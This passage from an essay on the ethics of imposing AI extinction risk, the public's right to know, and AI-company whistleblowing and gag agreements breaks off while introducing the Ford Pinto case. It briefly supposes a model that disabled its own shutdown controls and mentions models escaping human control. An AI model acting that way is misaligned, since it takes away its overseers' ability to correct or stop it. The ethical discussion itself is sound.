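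Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why no probability threshold gives the right answers. Making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody needs the neighbour's permission to do it. But suppose a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, aims it at his neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. If each gun has six chambers, the chance of killing the neighbour is 1 in 600,000. No amount of enjoyment would justify this, and a bystander would be allowed to use force to stop it.

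A threshold also neglects crowds. Smith discusses a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning the neighbour who shares it, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only the neighbour has a right against the dumping. Yet if the risks downstream are independent, the chance that the river poisons at least one person is

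1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) sets no threshold and holds that each of us has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. A prima facie right stands unless something overrides it, so anyone who exposes you to a risk needs a reason that justifies exposing you in particular. Smith reports a worry about views of this kind: a right can't be worth much if a wish for toast overrides it. Hansson's approach suggests an answer. One person's wish for toast does not override his neighbour's right, but a general permission to use toasters might, because the neighbour benefits from it too, whereas he gets nothing from a general permission to fire revolvers at people.

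Thomson and Hansson agree that imposing a serious risk requires a justification. They disagree about whether the endangered person has a right in the matter, which affects whether anyone owes him an explanation. Hansson's view better fits how the man would react if he found out about the revolver. He would say that Thomson had wronged him, not merely that she had broken a moral rule.

### A taxi at a lifting bridge

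*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), compares Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, to a taxi driver. The driver is carrying a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The passenger refuses the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

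Häggström notes three differences and thinks they all give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are far larger. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The first and third differences do count against Altman, but the larger stakes seem to give him reasons both to hold back and to go ahead, because a very useful AI system offers people much more than five minutes.

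The fact that the world survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that August doesn't settle whether the decision to release it was right. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a very heavy load across a bridge without reinforcing it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if it holds, she acted wrongly. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead although the report on the question called for further work. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who ran the test did not know that, and they had not told the public about the risk.

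Häggström then asks how small a risk would have to be. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If eight billion people each faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die. With a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, probably nobody dies, but everybody might. The dispute is about how to compare these totals. It matters less to any one person, whose own chance of dying is one in a million either way. Her claim to a justification therefore doesn't depend on how philosophers settle it.

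The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he estimates to be in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

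He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be

0.98^35 ≈ 49%.

But the main difficulty with the Faust parameter is that it reflects only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk for himself, but his neighbour, who would be exposed to the same risk, may accept no more than one in a million. If every company relies on its own leaders' figure, the leaders willing to accept the most risk decide for everyone.

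### The veto problem

Doctors deal with differences of this sort by asking for informed consent. They explain the risks of an operation, and each patient decides whether to have it. But one person cannot opt out of the risk of an AI catastrophe while her neighbours accept it. If everyone must consent, one refusal among eight billion people stops the project. Hansson points out that the same rule would let you stop me from driving through your town and let me stop you from heating your house with coal, which would create a "society of stalemates". If a majority is enough, the minority must live with a risk they refused, and it is misleading to say that they consented.

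Häggström accepts that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent from the population as a whole, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Many countries settle questions of war and taxation this way, and it gives the outvoted minority a fair hearing, though not a veto. It works less well across borders, because most of the people an American company might kill cannot vote in the United States. This is one reason Häggström wants American regulation to lead quickly to binding international agreements.

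Hansson looks for conditions under which people may expose one another to risk without asking permission each time. He does not think it is enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks. In one of his cases, the managers of a chemical factory with a serious gas leak can either send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one man.

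Allowing only risks that benefit the person who faces them, on the other hand, would be too strict. A stranger's driving puts you at risk without benefiting you, but you gain from a rule that lets everyone drive. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while someone who does buy them lives near the factory that supplies you. Hansson concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person who faces the risk. He adds "equitable" to exclude a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society.

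Frontier AI fits this exchange badly. Drivers endanger one another, but hardly anyone outside the AI industry exposes its staff to a risk of extinction in return. The benefits may be large and widespread, for example through better medicine, but a farmer who never uses a chatbot bears the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic employee with $40 million in shares. A defender of the industry would have to show that the farmer gets a fair share of the benefits, not just that humanity gains on balance.

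In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society, because nobody knows all the effects of a new technology until people use it. They concluded that the people subjected to it should give informed consent. Where engineers can't identify those people individually, they would let a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. They required that whatever a rational person would need to know first be published widely, in understandable form.

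van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks whether such a group has to be unanimous. If it does, the veto problem returns, and if it doesn't, the group's decision is hardly informed consent. He also observes that when a technology is really new, some of what a rational person would need to know has yet to be discovered. He therefore replaces consent with sixteen conditions, which he adapts from the ethics of medical research. Experimenters should inform the subjects, obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies, and let the subjects influence the experiment and withdraw from it. They should also contain any harm and, where they can't reverse it, compensate for it.

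AI companies could not meet all of these conditions for a risk of extinction, because nobody could opt out of the risk or be compensated afterwards. Informing the people at risk is one of the few conditions a company could start to meet immediately.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, objects that introducing a new technology is often not a true experiment. A scientist controls an experiment from outside, but when a technology depends on laws and on the people who operate it, there may be nobody outside to control it. This is a fair objection to the laboratory comparison, but it doesn't weaken the subjects' claim, because a developer who can't be sure of stopping what she has started has more to explain to them than a scientist who can.

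### From consent to information

Democratic consent, fair exchange and responsible experimentation are rival answers to the veto problem, but all three give people a claim to information. Without it, people can't vote on a risk, judge whether an exchange of risks is fair to them, or withdraw from an experiment.

A right to know also avoids the veto problem. When a company tells eight billion people about a danger, none of them gains the power to halt its work or to prevent anyone else from taking the risk. Someone who thinks that frontier AI should go ahead can therefore consistently accept this right. A haulage firm may drive petrol through a town without asking every resident, but it must still mark the tanker as hazardous. Hansson insists that a good enough reason overrides the right against risk without cancelling it. If so, the right may still require something of people who impose a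 risk with good reason, and telling the people in danger is a modest requirement.

A company might answer that it need not tell people about a risk because they would accept it if they understood it. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hansson points out that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree. Aaronson and his neighbour, for example, would not. A company that answers for the public is also judging its own case, and the obvious way to check its answer is to tell people about the risk and ask whether they accept it.

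Needing information does not always give someone a right to it. I might need to know a rival's plans to compete with him, but he doesn't owe them to me. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2005) says that a right to know typically presupposes a certain kind of relation between two parties and a strong need for or interest in the information. His example is a woman whose partner has HIV. She has a strong interest in knowing, and their relationship gives her a claim that he tell her. A company that endangers a stranger has also entered into a relation with her, even if she has never heard of the company, and few interests are stronger than her interest in staying alive. The contractor has no such relation with her because he isn't putting her at risk, though he must still warn her if he can do so easily.

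Lani Watson calls claims of this kind epistemic rights. In Cardiff University's *With the intent to defraud or mislead*, a piece on opioids and corporate propaganda, she defines them as rights that concern goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Someone violates an epistemic right by unjustifiably disregarding a duty that comes with it. A patient, for instance, has a right not to be misinformed by her doctor about her blood test results. Watson develops the idea in her book *The Right to Know*, which the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini describes as defending both citizens' right to know and corporations' duty to inform.

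The idea of epistemic rights helps separate two wrongs a company might commit. In the invented case, the company wrongs people by releasing a dangerous model and again by hiding the test result. Even if the release were justified, hiding the result might still be wrong.

### What people have a claim to know

A right to know needs limits, or companies would have to publish every worry an employee had. Van de Poel warns that some scenarios attract attention because they are thrilling, not because they are likely. He mentions "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who first described it, later said that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. A critic of Coxon might say the same about extinction. But this is a reason to state how likely a danger seems and how good the evidence is, not a reason for people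 who find it likely to keep quiet.

The philosopher Kevin Elliott bases an "ethics of expertise" on informed consent. According to the summary in EASE's *Ethical Issues* (2006), he argues that scientists must provide information in a way that helps people make their own decisions. A warning meant only to frighten people into supporting a ban would fail this test, as would a safety report meant only to calm them. *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies* adds that engineers should tell the public where scientific knowledge ends and judgement begins.

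Such limits matter because experts make mistakes. Hansson notes that for a lay person, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk of a complex technology. Suppose a company says that the chance of disaster is one in a million, and a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that its method is worthless and that the real risk is then one in a hundred. For her, the risk is about

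0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 10,000,

a hundred times the official figure. The figures are invented, but they show why she needs to know how the company reached its estimate as well as what the estimate is.

### A law for chemical plants

United States law already gives people a right to know about some of the chemical hazards near them. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of whom did not know what the plant stored or what to do when the gas reached them. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Under the Act, plants that hold hazardous chemicals above set quantities must report them to state and local emergency planners and to the fire department, and residents can ask to see the reports. Plants must notify the authorities at once of a dangerous release. Many must also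 report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and the government publishes the figures.

The Act gives residents no veto. A family that learns about a tank of chlorine at the end of its street can't order the owner to remove it, but it can move away, question the owner at a public meeting or vote for a mayor who promises to act. Residents don't have to prove that the plant is badly run before they can see the reports, because living near the danger is enough. The Act covers stored chemicals as well as those that escape.

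For AI, that last feature would require companies to disclose the hazards of models they use internally but have not released. California's SB 53 falls short of this because the state may keep companies' summaries of those hazards from the public. The 1986 Act also shows that a right to know can allow for trade secrets. A plant may withhold a chemical's exact identity if it can justify the trade-secret claim, but it must normally still say what kind of chemical it is. Similarly, an AI company could disclose that its model disabled its own shutdown controls without publishing the method that produced this behaviour.

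Chemical hazards are easier to report than the dangers of AI. A plant manager can weigh chlorine, and toxicologists know what it does to the lungs, but no one can measure a model's chance of escaping human control in the same way. A chemical plant also mainly endangers the people who live near it, whereas an extinction risk threatens everyone. This makes an AI disclosure law harder to write, but it also gives everyone a claim to be informed.

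### Who owes the information

The company has the first duty to inform the public about a risk, because it imposes the risk, holds the evidence and can easily publish it. Within the company, this duty falls on whoever decides what to release and what to disclose. In the hypothetical case, that is the chief executive.

Governments have a duty as well. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Their argument is about regulation, but *Guerra v. Italy* (1998) is a precedent for a duty to inform. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy for failing to give people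 who lived near a chemical factory the information they needed to assess its risks.

### When the company and the state both keep quiet

Suppose the company in the invented case hides the test result and no government discloses it. The company's employees do not inherit all of its duties. For example, if a firm fails to pay a supplier, its receptionist does not owe the supplier the money.

A duty to share information passes more easily from a company to its staff than a duty to pay money. The receptionist would have to pay the supplier from her own savings, but the evaluator can give people exactly what the company owes them. Keeping a secret also involves staff in a way that leaving a bill unpaid doesn't. The company can hide the result only while the people who know about it stay silent, and it counts on the evaluator's silence as part of her job. If she says nothing, she helps carry out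 its decision to keep people ignorant. The contractor's silence has the same effect, but he is not acting for the company.

Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022), in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, offer another reason to think that the duty passes to individuals. They argue that when an institution fails, its members have a duty to raise awareness of the failure and start to correct it, and that this duty extends to all members of a well-ordered society (roughly, one whose institutions work well). A person has practical reason to act on the duty once she is in a position to learn of the failure. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, but they say it can become more stringent for journalists when others have failed to take effective action. An employee whose company and government have both kept quiet seems to be in the same position as these journalists.

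But their argument makes the duty less special. They deny that journalists are the only watchdogs, because other citizens share the duty for the same reason. If this is right, the contractor shares it too once he has seen the screen. They also reject the popular idea that journalists are trustees of the public's right to know, since the public never gave them that job. They cite Ronald Dworkin, who asked whether anyone could have sued *The New York Times* if it had chosen not to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The public has not appointed AI researchers as its trustees either, so the employee's duty has to come from her part in the concealment.

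This explains why the duty passes to some employees much more readily than to others. The evaluator knows the result and helps to hide it. A pretraining researcher who heard about it from a colleague does less to hide it, though she does more if she has agreed to her managers' request to keep it quiet. A researcher in another department who has never heard of the result has nothing to disclose. If the company has already disclosed what its staff know, there is little duty left to pass to them.

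Even the evaluator inherits only part of the company's duty. The company owes people a full account of the risk, including the other tests, the planned safeguards and the reasons for the release. The evaluator may have seen only one result, and she can't answer questions for the company. But she can say that the hazard exists and that the company has not disclosed it, which is enough for a regulator or a journalist to start asking questions. If the company then publishes a full account, her inherited duty ends.

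The researcher also did not decide to impose the risk. The executive who approved the release could inform the public with a single announcement, so it would be unfair to expect her to give up as much as him to do so. If she has a duty to risk a lot, it more likely comes from her own contribution to the model or the public's reliance on her tests.

### A duty owed to the public

The public's right to know explains who can complain about a researcher's silence better than it explains how much she must sacrifice to speak up. A professional code may leave her answerable mainly to her colleagues, and the rules on share offerings protect investors, but the right to know belongs to everyone the company puts at risk. A fisherman in Indonesia who owns no shares and can't vote in American elections has the same claim to hear about the danger as a senator in Washington.

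People have a claim to know about a catastrophe that others may impose on them, even if they can do nothing to prevent it. This claim differs from the duty of rescue, which gives a researcher some excuse for silence if she expects people to ignore her. A patient with an incurable disease still has a claim to her diagnosis, because it is her life and she may want to decide how to spend what remains of it. People who learn that a company may kill them can make similar decisions.

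The fisherman may prefer not to know about the risk, and nobody has to make him listen. A company can meet much of its duty by publishing what it knows in a form people can find and understand, as a chemical plant does when it files its reports. Giving him a share of the profits would not inform him, and neither would an employee's silent resignation.

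## Do secrecy agreements, loyalty or influence from inside cancel the duty?

The evaluator in the invented case promised to keep her company's secrets when she took the job. She likes her colleagues, and she expects to make the next model safer if she stays. Each gives her some reason to keep the test result to herself, and that reason might outweigh a pro tanto duty to warn. The contractor has none of these reasons, because he signed nothing, has no ties to the staff and could not influence the company.

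### Why a promise of secrecy counts

A confidentiality agreement is a promise as well as a legal contract. The company let the evaluator see an unreleased model because she had promised not to describe it to outsiders. Selling a description to a competitor would wrong the company even if nobody found out. *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2018) draws on two explanations of why promises bind. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody could will a universal rule of making false promises whenever it was convenient, because people would stop believing promises. John Rawls argued that someone who benefits from the practice of promising and then breaks her own word free-rides on everyone who keeps theirs.

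Some promises are not morally binding. Boot, paraphrasing Lady Macbeth, says that swearing to kill an innocent child does not oblige anyone to do it. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, says that a gangster in the television series *The Sopranos* who promises his boss to keep quiet about a murder is not morally bound to do so.

Boot thinks a promise to respect classified documents is different, since keeping it does not normally require doing anything terrible. The same is true of a promise to keep most of an AI company's secrets, such as its training methods and business plans. The evaluator's agreement was therefore a valid promise when she signed it, and it still binds her for nearly everything she knows. It loses most of its force for the test result, because keeping that secret would help hide a grave danger from the people who face it.

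The company also can't release her from a duty she owes to someone else. Suppose a tenant promises her landlord not to mention that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide into the flat upstairs. Only the people upstairs could excuse her from warning them, and they don't know about the leak.

Pressure can weaken a promise too. Imagine a removal firm that loads your furniture into its van and won't unload it until you sign an agreement never to criticise the firm. If you sign and later post an honest review, the firm can hardly complain. It would have a better complaint if it had offered you £500 for your silence, because you could have refused and been no worse off. Even then, the agreement wouldn't bind you to stay silent about a driver who was too drunk to be on the road, because you can't sign away other road users' claim to safety.

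A promise may also fail to cover what someone could not foresee when making it. Someone who joined an AI company years ago to teach computers to play video games may have expected to keep its software secret, but not evidence that its products could kill people. This excuse is much weaker for someone who joined in 2026, after the industry's leaders had talked openly about extinction. She would have to justify breaking her promise by the gravity of the danger instead.

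### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

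Vox's follow-up story, which the blogger Hasnain quotes, described a termination letter that gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged the provision had existed since 2019. According to a comment in the online forum discussion *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, the only earlier warning was a line in the employment contract about signing a general release on departure.

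Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he "did not know this was happening and i should have". But Gizmodo reported that leaked documents carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and that it released most of them from the agreements.

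These agreements had little moral force. OpenAI was withholding pay that people had already earned, much as the removal firm withheld the furniture, and many staff could not have foreseen the terms when they joined. The agreements covered criticism as well as secrets, so a former researcher who told a reporter only that she thought OpenAI was reckless would have broken hers without revealing anything confidential. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods from competitors, but a much weaker one in stopping former staff from giving an honest opinion of it.

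The ban on mentioning the agreement could also mislead outsiders. They might have taken the small number of critics among former employees as a good sign, not knowing that those employees had to stay silent to keep their savings. Under those terms, Coxon's posts in September 2026 could have cost him the OpenAI equity he kept.

### What staff may say in 2026

Some AI researchers were still bound by lifelong bans on criticism after the scandal at OpenAI. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that some Google DeepMind staff in London had contracts that forbade them to criticise Google even after they left. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that staff checked their contracts after two colleagues resigned in October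 over the company's military work. Google said it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had dropped it for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

Staff want Google to remove the clause because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what would happen if they spoke out. Their legal worry is reasonable, but the assurance weakens the moral case for silence. The person you made a promise to can release you from it. A lender who says he will never sue for his money hasn't quite cancelled the debt, but he has lost most of his standing to complain if you don't pay. Google is in a similar position towards former employees who criticise it.

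Companies now write more about how staff may raise concerns, though the quality varies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a policy for reporting suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks that Anthropic is following those rules, and that they are too weak, would need another route. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies.)

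OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. Staff may report a safety concern anonymously inside the company, or go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. But OpenAI also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, and it forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. European Union law may protect someone who goes to the press because she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An evaluator in Dublin might therefore have protection that her colleague in San Francisco lacks, although people need the warning equally in both cases.

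AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but could not tell whether the promise against retaliation was legally enforceable. The policy also gave employees no way to appeal an outcome they disagreed with. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

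Under all these rules, an employee can still say a good deal without revealing a secret. "I help to build this technology, and I think it may kill us" describes her own beliefs. Hubinger said roughly that, gave a probability, and disclosed no test result. An ordinary confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse the pretraining researcher for hiding her opinion of the danger. A ban on criticism might cover that opinion, but it has little moral force against a sincere warning about people's lives.

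The evaluator faces a real conflict because she promised to keep confidential a result that the public needs to know. She can still keep most of her promise by taking the result to a regulator with the power to stop the release, or by saying publicly that the model has a serious undisclosed hazard without explaining how to reproduce it. If neither would protect people, she may have to disclose more. Her promise gives her a reason to reveal no more than she must to warn people, but it does not entitle her to leave them ignorant of a grave danger.

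### What a strong case for secrecy looks like

OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets partly by citing its technology's implications for American national security. If AI companies' secrets were like a government's, the evaluator would need a stronger reason to disclose one. Delmas examines people such as Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents about the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013. She accepts that a state may keep some things secret, including details of military operations. But she does not think a broken promise, disloyalty or harm fully explains what is wrong with leaking such secrets.

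In her explanation, citizens of a democracy decide together who holds which powers, including the power to determine what stays secret, and they set up courts and legislatures to check how officials use it. An official who leaks a document on her own authority bypasses that arrangement, which Delmas calls "political vigilantism". In her view, this is wrong unless something outweighs it, and the duty to respect the arrangement is weaker in a dictatorship, where citizens had no say.

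Delmas thinks a leak may be justified even in a democracy if it meets three conditions. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that citizens ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally have tried lawful routes first, unless they would be useless. She must take care to limit the harm, for example by removing names and choosing a responsible newspaper. Snowden did not complain to his superiors before he leaked. Delmas thinks he had a good reason, because four earlier whistleblowers at the agency had used lawful channels and suffered for it, and the government had prosecuted one of them.

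A company's case for secrecy lacks the democratic support a government's can have, because citizens never asked the company to decide what they should know about the risk of extinction. An employee who reveals its secrets may break a promise, but she doesn't override her fellow citizens' decision about who should hold power, and she may give them a chance to make such a decision. If the public's need to know about a serious danger can justify revealing a democratic government's secrets, it should more easily justify revealing a company's. The difference is smaller when a company does classified work for a government, because the secrets are then partly the state's.

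The argument from harm does apply to companies. A method for bypassing a model's bioweapon safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands, whoever owns it. But that danger justifies withholding only the method. Claims of harm also need checking. US officials said publishing the Pentagon Papers would endanger troops in Vietnam, and Delmas notes that no evidence ever supported this claim. An AI company has a commercial motive to exaggerate harm in the same way.

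In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro report the political theorist Rahul Sagar's argument that a leaker has only part of the relevant information, so she cannot know why officials kept something secret or what will follow if she reveals it. They reply that everyone who acts under uncertainty has this problem, and that a rule against acting on partial information would forbid nearly every disclosure. Sagar's point still gives the evaluator a reason to ask her managers questions first, since they may have fixed the fault last week without telling her. If they refuse to answer, they are partly responsible for the gaps in her knowledge and can't fairly cite those gaps as a reason for her to stay silent.

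### Loyalty to a company

The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985) that companies are not proper objects of loyalty. He thought loyalty belonged to relationships where people make sacrifices for one another without expecting a reward, as relatives and friends do. A company employs someone because she helps it make money, and it can dismiss her when she stops being useful. If she makes a serious sacrifice for it, she is treating a commercial arrangement like a friendship. Duska concluded that an employee who exposes her company's harmful conduct breaks no duty of loyalty to it.

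Duska's account of loyalty may be too narrow. A football supporter can stay loyal for fifty years to a club that has never heard of him, and we don't usually think his loyalty is a mistake. A researcher might feel the same way about the company where she did her best work. But if the supporter notices cracks in the stadium roof, his loyalty does not excuse staying silent while the crowd comes in. So even if people can be loyal to a company, that loyalty does not justify hiding a danger from outsiders.

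Loyalty to colleagues is a more plausible reason to stay silent. A researcher's colleagues may have taught her, covered for her when she was ill and spoken frankly because they trusted her. Kumar and Santoro describe the objection that a disclosure breaks an employee's mutual accountability with colleagues who might not approve of it. A public warning could also reduce the value of her colleagues' shares and bring reporters to their doors.

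For these reasons, the evaluator owes her colleagues some consideration. She could tell them about the warning before they read it in the news, leave out their names, and avoid repeating private remarks that the warning doesn't need. But a nurse who is fond of a surgeon still has to stop him from operating drunk. He may feel betrayed, but friendship doesn't entitle him to her help in endangering a patient. The evaluator's colleagues aren't entitled to her help in endangering the public either, and the dangerous model also threatens them and their families.

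Some employees feel loyal mainly to a shared mission. Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers (2004) defended "rational loyalty", which an employee owes to an organisation's stated values rather than to its managers. On this view, whistleblowing can be loyal when managers have abandoned the values they profess. An OpenAI employee who warned the public about a hazard that an executive had hidden could claim to be more loyal to the company's mission than the executive was.

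The same loyalty could lead someone at Anthropic to keep quiet. If staff there are right to trust no rival to build the technology as responsibly, criticism that weakens the company might put everyone in more danger. But an outsider with no attachment to Anthropic could make the same argument, so it doesn't depend on loyalty. Loyalty itself does not outweigh a duty to warn people of a grave danger, which leaves only the claim that an employee can protect them better by saying nothing.

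### Doing more good from inside

Suppose a safety researcher has influence inside her company. Her managers delayed one release because she objected, and she improved the safeguards on another. If she warns the public, the company may dismiss her or stop inviting her to the meetings where it makes such decisions. Her replacement may care less about safety, and the staff who remain may learn not to object. She therefore keeps quiet for the public's sake.

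This argument is harder to dismiss than an appeal to loyalty, because it concerns the safety of the people she owes the duty to. She also claims to make a difference that her replacement would not, so her argument differs from the excuse that somebody else would do her work anyway.

Some invented figures show what it depends on. Suppose that her work inside will save 24 lives in expectation, and that a public warning would save eight. If speaking would certainly end her influence, she does more good by staying silent. If there is a 50% chance that it would, the expected number of lives saved by speaking is

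8 + 0.5 × 24 = 20,

which is still fewer than 24. But if the chance is only 10%, the number is

8 + 0.9 × 24 = 29.6.

On these figures, she saves more lives by speaking out whenever the chance of losing her influence is below one in three. A researcher who assumes she must choose between warning and staying is treating that chance as 100%, and she needs evidence for that.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that the personal risk of speaking out is often much lower, at least when the warning is general. Hubinger stated his fears under his own name and kept his job. More than a thousand people at the leading companies signed the July letter, and International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy. Hubinger is a senior researcher who also defended his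 employer, so a junior critic might fare worse.

OpenAI's record is less reassuring, though the reasons for its October dismissals are in dispute. Sayidali and colleagues report that earlier, in January, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she is right, people can also lose their influence by objecting inside a company, so keeping quiet in public does not reliably protect it.

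A well-paid employee has a financial motive to accept the argument for staying to influence the company from inside, so she should be able to name decisions that went differently because of her. If she can't name one from the past year, she probably has less influence than she believes. She could also ask whether she would accept the same argument from a chemist at a tobacco company who says he is making cigarettes a little safer. The argument is especially hard for a pretraining researcher to use, because her managers may never ask her about safety.

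Sofia Liguori, one of the two researchers who left Google DeepMind in October, tried to change the company from inside. She was concerned about the military use of AI rather than extinction. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that after returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting. She and more than 600 colleagues later petitioned Google's chief executive against a contract with the Pentagon, but Google signed it.

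Liguori told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from inside, but that the mental toll had become too great. She resigned on 20 October and criticised Google publicly despite the lifelong ban in her contract. Within weeks, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. Her public criticism and the protests of colleagues who stayed had helped to bring this about, but neither ended the military contracts. The case suggests that employees who leave and those who stay can help each other, though it doesn't show which of them generally achieve more.

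The argument may also never stop applying. If a researcher keeps quiet to protect her influence, she may earn a promotion, which gives her more influence to protect. As the danger grows, her position will seem even more valuable. By this reasoning, she might still be silent on the day of the catastrophe and think each year's silence had been justified. An undercover police officer may also have to keep quiet for years, but he has a superior who can end the operation and a case that he expects to bring to court.

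A researcher who means to speak out eventually can set similar limits. She might write down what would make her go public, such as the release of a model that failed a safety test, and give a copy to someone outside the company who will hold her to it. If she refuses to name any such event, she is giving up her warning rather than postponing it.

Influence from inside can therefore outweigh the duty to warn for a time, when an employee has a realistic chance of removing a particular danger and a public warning would ruin that chance. If the evaluator has persuaded the board to consider her test result on Friday, and the company will not release the model before then, she may reasonably wait until Friday. If the board hears her out and approves the release anyway, the chance to influence that meeting no longer justifies her silence.

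## How much must an ordinary researcher give up in order to warn?

On 10 August 1978 a van ran into the back of a Ford Pinto on a highway in Indiana. The car caught fire, and the three teenage girls inside died of their burns. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Ford's engineers had known that the fuel tank was vulnerable in a rear-end collision and that a cheap part would make it safer, but managers sold the car without the part.

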